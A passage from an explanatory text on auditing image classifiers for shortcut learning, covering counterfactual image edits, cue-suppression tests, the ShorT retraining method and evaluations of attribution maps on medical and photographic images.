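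2. Partly hide the original image under random noise.
3. Remove the noise in small steps. At each step, adjust the image so that the cue classifier becomes more confident that the pacemaker is absent, with a penalty for moving away from the original.
4. Halfway through, start comparing the emerging image with the original. Keep the changes only where the difference is large, and restore the original everywhere else.
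5. Run the audited model on the original and the edited image, and record how much its predicted probability changes.

An earlier method, DiME, generates a complete clean image at every step to calculate the next adjustment. FastDiME uses a quick estimate of that image instead, which cut the time for 1,000 face photographs from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

To find out whether the method detects reliance, Weng and colleagues built three training sets for each of four cues. The cue was present in 50%, 75% or 100% of the images with the positive label. At 50% the sets were balanced, so the cue carried no information about the label. They trained a classifier on each set, then added or removed the cue in a balanced test set. The table gives the average size of the change in predicted probability, ignoring its direction:

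| Label | Cue | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Age of a face | Smile | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The change grows with the correlation in every row, as expected. All four classifiers trained at 100% correlation had an AUC of 0.98 on i.i.d. test images, but only 0.58 to 0.70 on the balanced test set.

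The 50% column shows how large a change can be without a shortcut. Those classifiers were trained on balanced data, where the pacemaker didn't help predict the label, yet the edits still moved their output by 0.12 on average. The edits probably altered other details too, and because the average ignores direction, small increases and decreases don't cancel out. An auditor who measured 0.12 on a single model couldn't tell whether it indicated a shortcut without a comparison model trained on balanced data.

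Recording whether the probability rose or fell helps tell the classifiers apart. When the edits removed real pacemakers, the probability of an enlarged heart fell by an average of 0.40 for the classifier trained at 100% and 0.14 for the one trained at 75%, but rose by 0.01 for the one trained at 50%. These averages separate the 75% and 50% classifiers much better than 0.15 and 0.12, which ignore direction.

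The direction of the change in output can also reveal side effects of the editing. For the age classifier trained at 50%, the probability fell by 0.09 when the edits removed a smile and by 0.04 when they added one. If the smile were responsible, the changes would have opposite signs, so the editing itself probably lowered the probability.

Some edits worked better than others, so the rows of the table can't safely be compared. The cue classifier's output changed by an average of 0.76 after the pacemaker edits but only 0.22 after the chest-drain edits. The effects in the chest-drain row may therefore be small partly because the method did not fully remove or add some drains.

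#### When the edit changes more than the cue

A generative model can learn the same spurious correlation as the classifier being audited. If most patients with pacemakers in its training data have enlarged hearts, the generative model may shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker. The classifier's output would then change for a legitimate reason, and the auditor would mistake this for a shortcut. Weng and colleagues reduced the risk by training the medical cue classifiers only on images of diseased patients and by confining the changes to a small area. They still found that the method sometimes changed more of a face than the smile.

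Despite this risk, edits can show which of two correlated cues a model uses when test-set accuracy can't. Suppose that X-rays with pacemakers usually also carry text markers. A model that relies on either cue would do worse on images without them, so the drop in accuracy wouldn't show which one it uses. Removing only the pacemaker from an image and measuring how the output changes would show whether the model relies on the pacemaker.

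Some cues affect the whole image, so the edit can't be confined to one area. An example is the direction of the X-ray beam. Patients who can stand usually have the beam enter from behind, while those too ill to stand have it enter from the front. A classifier could therefore use the view to predict pleural effusion. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built a generator that takes the view and the patient's sex, age and effusion status as inputs. It converts a real X-ray into noise, then regenerates it with one input changed. They checked the edits in three ways:

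- **Effectiveness:** separate classifiers should find that the chosen property changed and the others didn't.
- **Composition:** regenerating the image with no inputs changed should give back the original.
- **Reversibility:** changing a property and then changing it back should also give back the original.

After the view edits, the view classifier detected the new view in 99.6% of images, and the sex classifier was still correct in 94.8%. The effusion classifiers matched the patient's original status in only 72.6%, compared with 80.7% after sex edits and 82.7% after age edits. The effusion classifiers also make mistakes on real X-rays, so the generator didn't cause every mismatch. But the view edits may have altered some of the evidence for effusion, which would matter in an audit of effusion classifiers.

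Xing and colleagues ran such an audit on classifiers trained at ten levels of correlation between view and effusion. As the correlation rose, the share of effusion predictions that changed when they switched the view rose from 11% to 47%. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so it did not clearly reveal this change. The 11% comes from a classifier trained with no correlation, so it serves as a baseline, like the blank patch. The rise above that baseline is better evidence of a shortcut than the 47% alone.

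The results of the checks depend on the classifier used. When the researchers edited effusion itself, the edit's measured success rate on the same images ranged from 32.0% to 47.2% across six public classifiers. The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the inputs and the image. For example, if bedridden patients have more tubes and the generator has no input for tubes, it may add a tube when it changes the view.

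### Weakening a cue across the whole image

Texture, colour and shape are present throughout a photograph, so there is usually no single object to remove. A suppression test weakens one of them and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Burgert and colleagues developed such tests as an alternative to the cue-conflict experiment, because of their objections to its images. They used three main edits:

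- **Shape:** patch shuffling cuts the image into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel.
- **Texture:** a bilateral filter averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fur and grass but keeps most edges sharp.
- **Colour:** greyscale conversion removes it.

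A good suppression edit weakens its target cue and leaves the others intact. Burgert and colleagues checked this on 800 ImageNet photographs. They measured texture by local variance, which is how much the brightness varies within small windows, and high-frequency energy, which is the share of the image's energy in fine detail. They measured shape by edge similarity, which compares the edges before and after the edit, and gradient correlation, which compares how the brightness changes from pixel to pixel. An unedited image scores 1 on every measure. The greyscale figures come from a later study, *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

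| Edit | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.548 | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.855 |
| Patch shuffling, 6-by-6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.205 | 0.147 |
| Greyscale | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.995 |

Each edit mainly affects its target. The greyscale result is unsurprising because the measures use only brightness. The texture scores for patch shuffling are less reassuring than they look because the researchers capped both texture measures at 1. Shuffling adds fine detail by creating artificial edges where the squares meet, but the capped scores can't show any increase.

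#### What people and networks lose

Burgert and colleagues then tested people and networks on 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any picture, for 200 milliseconds. They chose from a list of written category names or clicked "not clear". The table gives accuracy after each edit as a share of accuracy on the original photographs:

| Observer | Shape, 3-by-3 | Shape, 6-by-6 | Texture | Colour |
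|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture but only 28% when its local shapes were broken up. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias toward texture. The same result held for 88% of the 1,000 classes in the full ImageNet. Corn, zebras and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape, which makes sense because they have repeating patterns.

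The gap between people and networks is smaller than it appears in the table. A network's answer counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 50%, while people only had to pick a category. When the researchers accepted the network's most probable category, the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 36.1% of its accuracy under 6-by-6 shuffling, which put it 40 points behind people instead of 49.

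Modern training raised the ResNet-50's figure from 27.6% to 61.8% without changing the architecture, so the heavy dependence on local shape isn't built into such networks. But that training includes pictures with patches erased or replaced by pieces of other pictures, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge resembles patch shuffling. The network may have become used to such damage without relying any less on local shape.

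#### A control for patch shuffling

To find out how much of the loss came from the artificial edges, the researchers ran a control edit. They copied the thin lines along the edges of the squares from a shuffled image and laid them over the unshuffled original. This table shows the share of accuracy that networks kept with an 8-by-8 grid:

| Network | Grid lines only | Full shuffling |
|---|---|---|
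| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

Burgert and colleagues correctly concluded that the artificial edges alone don't explain the losses, but the edges matter a lot for some networks. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost 46 points from the lines alone, about half of what it lost under full shuffling. For the modern ResNet-50, the share was about two thirds. The lines also interrupt some real contours, so part of that loss comes from damage to shape.

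Subtracting the loss caused by the lines changes the ranking. Shuffling lowers ConvNeXtV2's accuracy by a further 56 points, the ordinary ResNet-50's by 47 and the modern ResNet-50's by 21. The 47 may be too low, because the ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no accuracy left to lose. Judged by the right-hand column alone, the modern ResNet-50 and ConvNeXtV2 would have seemed equally dependent on shape.

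### Can suppression show which cue matters more?

Concluding that a network relies more on shape than on texture requires assuming that both edits were equally strong. In the validation table, the bilateral filter left about half of the measured texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the measured shape. The two measures use different scales, but the human results also suggest that shuffling does more damage, since it was the only edit that substantially reduced people's accuracy.

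Jiang and colleagues make this objection to the study by Burgert and colleagues. A loss of accuracy depends both on how much the model relies on a cue and on how much useful information the edit destroys. They propose measuring the destruction separately, using how well the categories can still be told apart. They describe each image with fixed formulas for its patterns at several scales, then find the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories in unedited images. For any set of images, they calculate

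*J* = spread between the category averages / spread within the categories

and define the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) as

SDI = 1 − *J*(edited images) / *J*(original images)

For instance, if *J* falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the SDI is 0.25. The researchers weakened texture with Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels regardless of colour, and shape with grid distortion, which warps the image smoothly. They ran both at many strengths and compared results at similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

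This contradicts Burgert and colleagues, but the reason may be that Jiang and colleagues replaced both edits, rather than that they matched them by SDI. In a preliminary comparison at a single strength, before any matching, four of the five networks already kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64.1% under blur and 72.3% under distortion. Blur also damages contours more than a bilateral filter does, with a gradient correlation of 0.567 compared with 0.855, so some of the loss attributed to texture may come from damage to shape.

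Another weakness is specific to the SDI. The researchers used the same 800 images to choose the combinations that separate the categories and to measure *J*, which probably makes the unedited images look more separable than they are. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the edits, models, images and formulas they used.

Neither study settles which cue matters more to convolutional networks. Comparing models under the same edit is more reliable than comparing cues, because every model is tested on the same damaged images. For example, both studies found that vision transformers generally lose less accuracy than many convolutional networks when either shape or texture is suppressed. An auditor rarely needs to rank the cues. She can weaken the unwanted cue by several amounts and compare the audited model's drop in accuracy with that of a model known not to rely on the cue.

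### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Comparing datasets requires a correction for chance, because guessing is more successful when there are fewer classes. Burgert and colleagues use

relative accuracy = (accuracy after the edit − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

Suppose an edit lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% on a task with two classes. Guessing would give 50%, so the classifier keeps (60 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 25% of its above-chance accuracy. The simple ratio, 60 / 90 = 67%, makes the loss look moderate because it includes accuracy that could come from guessing.

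They applied the three kinds of edit to ResNet-50 networks trained on five datasets of ordinary photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images. On photographs, breaking up local shape reduced accuracy the most, while smoothing the texture and removing the colour had little effect. On the medical datasets, the networks depended heavily on colour, except for a set of chest X-rays, which have no colour. Texture mattered for tissue samples and blood cells but had little effect on images of skin and retinas. The satellite networks depended most on texture and also lost accuracy without colour, probably because fields and residential areas look more like patterns than like objects with an outline.

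Some of these differences come from how the networks were trained. In the main comparison, most of the photograph networks had first been trained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks started from scratch. Photograph networks that started from scratch were more sensitive to the loss of texture and colour. Satellite networks first trained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less accuracy than those trained from scratch when texture or colour was suppressed. The broad pattern remained, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a medical classifier depends on colour just because the ones tested here did.

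Burgert and colleagues also warn that shape, texture and colour overlap, so no edit isolates one of them completely. A smoothed photograph still contains some texture, and a shuffled one still contains some shape. If a network keeps its accuracy after an edit, it may be using what is left of the cue the edit was meant to remove.

### When the cue can't be edited

Age affects the bones, the heart and the lungs, so nobody can remove it from an X-ray and leave the rest unchanged. Xing and colleagues used a generator to edit age, then estimated the age in the edited X-rays with a separate network. The estimates differed from the intended ages by 9.4 years on average, compared with an error of about 5 years on real X-rays. Age is also a legitimate predictor of many diseases, so even a perfect edit wouldn't show whether the classifier uses it improperly.

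Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, change the model instead of the image. Their method, ShorT, retrains the model many times, varies how strongly it encodes age, and checks whether its fairness changes too. They use a narrower definition of a shortcut than usual: an effect of the attribute that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The procedure has five steps:

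1. Give the network two outputs, one for the disease and one for age, both calculated from the same internal features.
2. During training, multiply the adjustments that come from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features encode age more strongly, and a negative one reverses the adjustments, so that the features encode it less.
3. Repeat this with 25 factors and five random starting points for each, which gives 125 models.
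4. Train a probe to predict age from each model's features. The smaller its average error, the more strongly the model encodes age.
5. Measure each model's fairness, then calculate the correlation between encoding and unfairness across all the models that still perform acceptably.

The fairness measure, called separation, describes how much the rates of correct detections and false alarms change with age. A separation of 0 means no steady change. For a separation of *s*, the approximate relative change in performance over Δ*a* years is e^(*s*Δ*a*) − 1, so a separation of 0.01 means a change of about 10.5% per decade.

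Brown and colleagues first tested ShorT on effusion. In the original X-ray collection, patients with effusion were on average about three years older than those without it. They made a biased version by dropping some older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, which widened the gap to 11.2 years. They also made a balanced version with nearly the same ages in both groups. The table includes two further tasks and uses Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently two quantities rise or fall together.

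| Task | Attribute | Correlation with unfairness | Shortcut detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | −0.224 | Yes |
| Effusion, biased data | Age | −0.668 | Yes |
| Effusion, balanced data | Age | 0.116 | No |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.469 | Yes |
| Acne | Age | −0.177 | No |

The age correlations are negative when there is a shortcut because a larger error means weaker encoding. For race, encoding is measured by the AUC of race predictions, so a shortcut gives a positive correlation. The effusion results are good evidence that the method works, since the correlation grew when the researchers strengthened the link between age and disease and stopped being significant when they removed it.

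The experiment also confirms that encoding alone isn't evidence of a shortcut. Among models that encoded age about equally strongly, predicting it with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, only those trained on biased data were seriously unfair. Their average separation was 0.0384, or 47% per decade, compared with 0.0016, or 1.6% per decade, for models trained on balanced data.

Evaluators have to consider accuracy alongside fairness. On the original effusion data, weakening the encoding of age made the models slightly fairer but less accurate. In the enlarged-heart task, some models were fairer than the ordinary ones and equally accurate. This suggests that encoding race had made the ordinary models less fair without making them more accurate.

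The acne result is harder to interpret. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than those with other skin conditions, and the models encoded age strongly and missed more cases in older patients. Brown and colleagues found no significant correlation and suggest that the unfairness could have other causes, such as acne looking different in older people or having less reliable labels. But the correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, and there were too few models to tell the two values apart, so the acne models may still use a weak shortcut.

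ShorT is most useful when an attribute can't be edited cleanly or is partly legitimate to use. It requires demographic labels, enough patients in each group to measure fairness, and retrained models that vary widely in how strongly they encode the attribute. It detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure how much harm it does. Because all 125 models are newly trained, the result applies to the training procedure, not to an existing model. An auditor who can't retrain a model has to rely on edits and controlled test sets instead.

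## Checking with attribution maps

An attribution map scores each pixel or region of an image for its contribution to the output. Making one requires no new images or retraining. In a well-known example, which Adebayo and colleagues recount, Ribeiro and colleagues used a map in 2016 to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But several later studies found that people struggle to spot shortcuts with maps.

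### How the common maps work

The simplest map is the input gradient. If *z* is the network's score for a class and *x* is the brightness of one pixel, the map's value at that pixel is

|∂*z*/∂*x*|

A gradient map shows how fast the classifier's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Gradient maps tend to look grainy. SmoothGrad reduces the grain by adding random noise to many copies of the image, computing a gradient map for each copy, and averaging the maps.

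The gradient can miss a cue that the network relies on. Suppose that a tag's brightness runs from 0 to 1, and that the class score rises by 4 points per unit of brightness up to 0.5 and then stays level. At full brightness the tag contributes 2 points, but the gradient there is 0. Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image, usually all black, and averaging the gradient on the way to the real image:

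(*x* − *x*′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*z*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x* dα

Here *x*′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. In the example, the slope is 4 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 2. The tag differs from the baseline by 1, so its attribution is 1 × 2 = 2. Across the whole image, the attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's.

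The choice of baseline affects which pixels the map can highlight. With a black baseline, *x* − *x*′ is zero for every black pixel, so the map can't highlight a black border or the dark corners in some skin photographs, however much the network uses them.

Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient. It sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network, which produces sharp, clean pictures. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids that each respond to some pattern. It weights each grid by how strongly the class score depends on it on average, adds up the weighted grids, and keeps the positive values. It then stretches the resulting coarse heatmap over the image. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM does poorly at locating several objects of the same class.

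Two related tools don't score the pixels of the image under test. One is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures how much the classifier's prediction of a class depends on a concept the auditor names, such as "hospital tag". The auditor collects images with and without tags, then trains a linear probe on one of the network's layers to tell the two sets apart. The probe gives a direction in that layer that represents the tag. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which a small step in that direction would raise the class score.

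Training-example ranking orders the training images by their effect on one prediction. Influence functions, a common version, estimate how the error on a test image would change if a training image had slightly more weight during training. If the top-ranked images for a tagged X-ray all have tags, the model may be relying on the tag.

### Does the map depend on the model?

A map can reveal a shortcut only if it would look different for a network that had learned something else. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. A useful map should look very different after either change.

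Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the parameters became random, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. For one hand X-ray, the map from a network trained to estimate bone age was virtually indistinguishable from the map from an untrained one. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores changed almost at once, but the outline of the photographed bird stayed visible because the formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Some of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. People find such maps plausible because edges coincide with objects.

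*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the checks depends on the task and the data. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore pass on another. Passing also doesn't show that a map is correct, since a map can depend on the model and still highlight the wrong things.

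### Testing for a suspected, visible cue

Maps are most useful when the auditor already suspects a cue that she can see and outline, preferably one that edits have shown to affect the output. She then proceeds as follows:

1. Collect images that contain the cue, or paste it into images that don't. She needs many, because, as *ExSum* (2022) points out, the claim that a model relies on a watermark is about images in general, and each map covers only one.
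2. Mark the cue's region in each image.
3. Compute the map for the class that the cue goes with, even where the model predicts a different class.
4. Add up the absolute attributions inside the region and divide by the total for the image.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a model known not to use the cue, such as one trained on images where the cue carries no information and with a spurious score near zero.

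An invented example shows why the last step matters. Suppose a tag covers 2% of each X-ray, and these are the average shares of attribution inside its region:

| Images | Audited model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| With the tag | 31% | 12% |
| Without the tag | 3% | 2% |

The audited model's maps put 31% of the attribution on the tag, more than 15 times the tag's share of the image area. The comparison model doesn't use the tag, but its maps still put 12% there on the same images. The maps partly reflect the tag's bright letters and sharp edges, so only the remaining 19 points are evidence of the shortcut.

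Images in which the cue and the label disagree can be especially informative. *ViG-Bias* (2024) used portraits to test a blond-hair classifier that had learned to use gender, and measured how much Grad-CAM's highlighted area overlapped with the hair and with the face. The overlap with the face was clearly higher in the images that went against the correlation.

### The tag, the stripe and the blur

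Adebayo and colleagues ran the most thorough test of maps for finding shortcuts in the 2022 study that introduced the spurious score. On the hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, they compared "faulty" models, which relied on a planted tag, stripe or background blur, with "normal" models, which didn't. They trained five models for each condition, from different starting points.

They judged the maps by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the patterns in two pictures and gives 1 if they are identical. Since they had planted the cues themselves, they could also draw an ideal map for a faulty model, with all the attribution on the cue and none elsewhere. They defined three measures:

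- **Known-signal match:** the similarity between the faulty model's map and the ideal map, on images that contain the cue. It should be high.
- **Unknown-signal match:** the similarity between the faulty and the normal model's maps, on images without the cue. If it is high, nothing in the maps would warn an auditor who has only such images. The paper calls this the cause-for-concern measure.
- **False-alarm match:** the similarity between the normal and the faulty model's maps, on images that contain the cue. If it is high, an auditor may accuse a normal model of using the cue. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map instead.

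The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

| Map | Known-signal | Unknown-signal | False-alarm | False-alarm, against the ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag both when the model relied on it (first column) and when it didn't (last column). The scores in the two columns differ by 0.09 for the gradient and by at most 0.21 for any kind of map. On knee X-rays, SmoothGrad scored 0.49 for faulty models and 0.48 for normal ones. On dog photographs, gradient maps of normal models matched the ideal map better (0.76) than those of faulty models did (0.71). An auditor who saw a bright patch over the tag in one of these maps would have learned very little about whether the model relied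 on the tag.

Attribution maps highlight a tag partly because it is conspicuous. *Feature salience* (2026) argues from experiments with watermarks and image lightness that this is a general problem, and that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out rather than how informative it is for the task.

The stripe gave similar results to the tag. The blur was much harder to find, even for someone who knew about it. The known-signal match was between 0.13 and 0.21 on hand X-rays and never exceeded 0.35 on the other images. TCAV also detected the tag and the stripe but missed the blur.

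The numbers for blur are less certain than those for the tag. Another table in the paper's appendix gives values between 0.49 and 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Also, the ideal map for blur fills the whole background. Gradient maps consist of scattered dots, so they might match it poorly even if they responded to the blur.

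The other two tools worked only when the researchers tested for the cue explicitly. When they gave TCAV only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, its scores for faulty and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. Training-example ranking returned tagged training images only if the test image also had a tag. A common quality measure for it is the share of top-ranked training images from the same class as the test image. This share was higher for faulty models, so the ranking could even make them look better than normal ones.

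### When nobody suspects the cue

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps don't reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for, but their evidence for this from the maps alone is weak. By their scale, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored 0.35 to 0.39 on the unknown-signal measure, so the faulty models' maps looked quite different from the normal models' maps on images without a tag. For blur, the same methods scored 0.24 to 0.29. Taken literally, these values suggest that the maps did contain a warning.

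Interpreting these values requires knowing the similarity between two normal models that differ only in their random starting points. If that were also about 0.37, the shortcut would have made no visible difference to the maps, whereas 0.80 would mean it had changed them a great deal. The researchers could have calculated this from their five models per condition, but neither the paper nor its appendix gives the figure. The only reference values are for pairs of random images (below 0.00023) and pairs of natural images (below 0.005), which are far too different from maps of the same X-ray to serve as a baseline. The unknown-signal measure therefore doesn't show whether the shortcut changed the maps.

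Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found a further problem with the measure, using artificial maps for a simple task with hearts and ovals. Ideal maps, which marked the planted stripe or the place where it would have been, scored 0.991. Maps of noise scored 0.996, so the measure barely separated perfect maps from useless ones. In the original study, random pictures scored almost 0. The two teams probably scaled their maps differently, which would affect the scores because SSIM contains constants that depend on the assumed range of pixel values. If so, the "weak, moderate, high" scale can't be carried over from one study to another.

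Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity score with a second classifier. They trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models for each planted cue, made maps with Integrated Gradients, and trained the classifier to tell from a map which kind of model it came from. They then tested it on maps from 60 other models. It was right 72 to 83% of the time on simple flat shapes and 99 to 100% on computer-generated scenes with three-dimensional objects, compared with 50% for guessing. On the scenes, it did almost as well with images that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes, even though the researchers could see nothing suspicious in those maps.

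This supplies the missing baseline, at least for these images. The classifier had to succeed on new models with different starting points, so the effect of the shortcut must have exceeded the ordinary variation between models. However, the classifier doesn't give auditors a way to find unknown cues, because training it required dozens of models that relied on the cue in question, and an auditor who could produce those would already know what to look for.

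### What people make of the maps

The better evidence that people miss unknown shortcuts comes from the user study that Adebayo and colleagues ran alongside their measurements. They asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told one group that the model might rely on spurious cues and told the other nothing. The table gives the median ratings:

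| Explanation shown | Uninformed: normal model | Uninformed: faulty model | Informed: normal model | Informed: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Uninformed users did not conclusively reject the faulty model with any method. Informed users rejected it only with TCAV, which gave the only median below the midpoint of the scale. This makes sense because TCAV gives a number for a named concept, while a user has to interpret a map.

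Still, the explanations were of some use to the uninformed group. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, these users gave the faulty model a median rating one point lower than the normal one, while those who saw no explanation rated both models the same. The gap was also only one point for informed users with TCAV. The explanations may have made people hesitate without showing them what was wrong, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

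The participants were also less expert than the paper's references to practitioners suggest. Of the 200, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had little or no familiarity with the field. Experienced auditors might do better, but the study doesn't report results for experienced participants separately.

In other user studies, described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people saw a few of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new images. One task used a biased husky classifier. Uninformative explanations made people's predictions worse than no explanations did, so a poor map can do harm. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether maps gave them enough information and made them trust the model's classification. Such ratings aren't evidence that a map reveals shortcuts, because a clear picture of the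 wrong cue might also be rated highly.

### More favourable results on chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more positive conclusion. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart and added one of three cues to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive images. The cues were a hospital tag, bright vertical lines like those caused by dirt in the scanner, and a slanted dark area across the bottom. The test images contained the cue in the same proportion, so accuracy didn't reveal that a classifier relied on it. Accuracy rose as the cue became more common, and the AUC was almost 1 when all positive images contained it.

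Their main measure is

confounder sensitivity = cue pixels among the top 10% of attributions / all cue pixels

A map that ranked the pixels at random would score about 0.10. The second measure compares the maps of an image with and without the cue. These maps should differ if the cue changed the prediction. Both measures cover only images in which adding the cue changed the predicted label.

SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP estimates a region's contribution by hiding regions in different combinations. It found the tag extremely well but was much less effective on the bright lines, probably because its regions can cover a small tag completely but not a set of thin lines. Attri-Net is a classifier designed so that its own maps determine its predictions. It was the most consistent across the three cues, but it is a separate model, so an auditor can't use it to explain an existing classifier.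 Gradient-based methods did poorly, and Guided Backpropagation gave similar scores whether or not the training images had contained the cue.

That last comparison is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems. Sun and colleagues say an ideal method would score 0 for a classifier trained without the cue, but they counted only images in which adding the cue changed the predicted label. The cue did affect the output for those images, even if the classifier had never learned to associate it with the disease, so a good map could reasonably highlight it. Some of the classifiers trained at 100% also have no result, because none of their images met this criterion.

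### Why the verdicts differ

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Sun and colleagues looked at images that contained the cue and knew where it was. Under the same conditions, Adebayo and colleagues also found that maps highlight a tag. Their negative conclusion rests mostly on false alarms, blur and users who didn't know about the cue, whereas Sun and colleagues tested no users and no cue as diffuse as blur. The studies also scored maps differently. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal that has no attribution outside the cue, so a map scores lower if it also shows the bones that a model uses. Confounder sensitivity, the measure Sun and colleagues used, has no such penalty. The only method both studies tested was Guided Backpropagation, and both found that it highlights cues almost regardless of what the model learned.

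Attribution maps can also miss a shortcut when the cue is absent from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to every training image of a sheep and none of a cow. The network learned to rely on the square and often labelled ordinary sheep as cows. For one such sheep, Grad-CAM highlighted the animal, which would reassure an auditor. But the network made the mistake because the square was missing, which a map of the test image can't show.

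Their own method looks for the cause in the training data. For each training image, it calculates the direction in which the network's parameters would have to move to reduce the error on that image, and does the same for the test image. The cosine of the angle between the two directions measures how closely the images are related from the network's point of view:

similarity = cos(∇ error on the test image, ∇ error on the training image)

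The method then takes the gradient of this similarity with respect to the training image's pixels to produce a map of that image. For the misclassified sheep, the top training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square. When the researchers raised the share of training images with the square, the classifier did worse on ordinary sheep and the maps gave the square more weight. The method requires access to the training data, and the test used a single planted cue that is easy to see.

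Grad-CAM doesn't always miss an absent cue. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network that had learned to treat a white square in the corner as the sign of an automobile. The table shows how often the strongest point of the map fell on that corner:

| Test images | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| With the square | 96% | 100% |
| Without the square | 56% | 92% |

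Here Grad-CAM highlighted the corner even when it was empty. The result may differ from the sheep example because the maps explained different classes. A map for "automobile" can highlight where the network detects signs of an automobile, but a map for "cow" need not highlight the place where a sign of sheep is missing. The networks and images also differed, and Bacha and George show only a few examples, so the auditor shouldn't count on either outcome.

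### Comparing maps across a whole dataset

Some cues are impossible to outline because nobody can see them. A network can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, but doctors generally can't point to the features it uses. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, handle such cues by comparing the maps of three models:

- **A**, the audited model, which predicts the disease
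- **B**, a model trained to predict the patient's sex
- **C**, a comparison model that predicts the disease but learned from data balanced by sex

Their method, OSCAR, divides every image into the same regions and ranks these by their average attribution. It then takes each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one ranking per model. If A uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble B's more than C's ranking can explain. The measure of this is the partial correlation:

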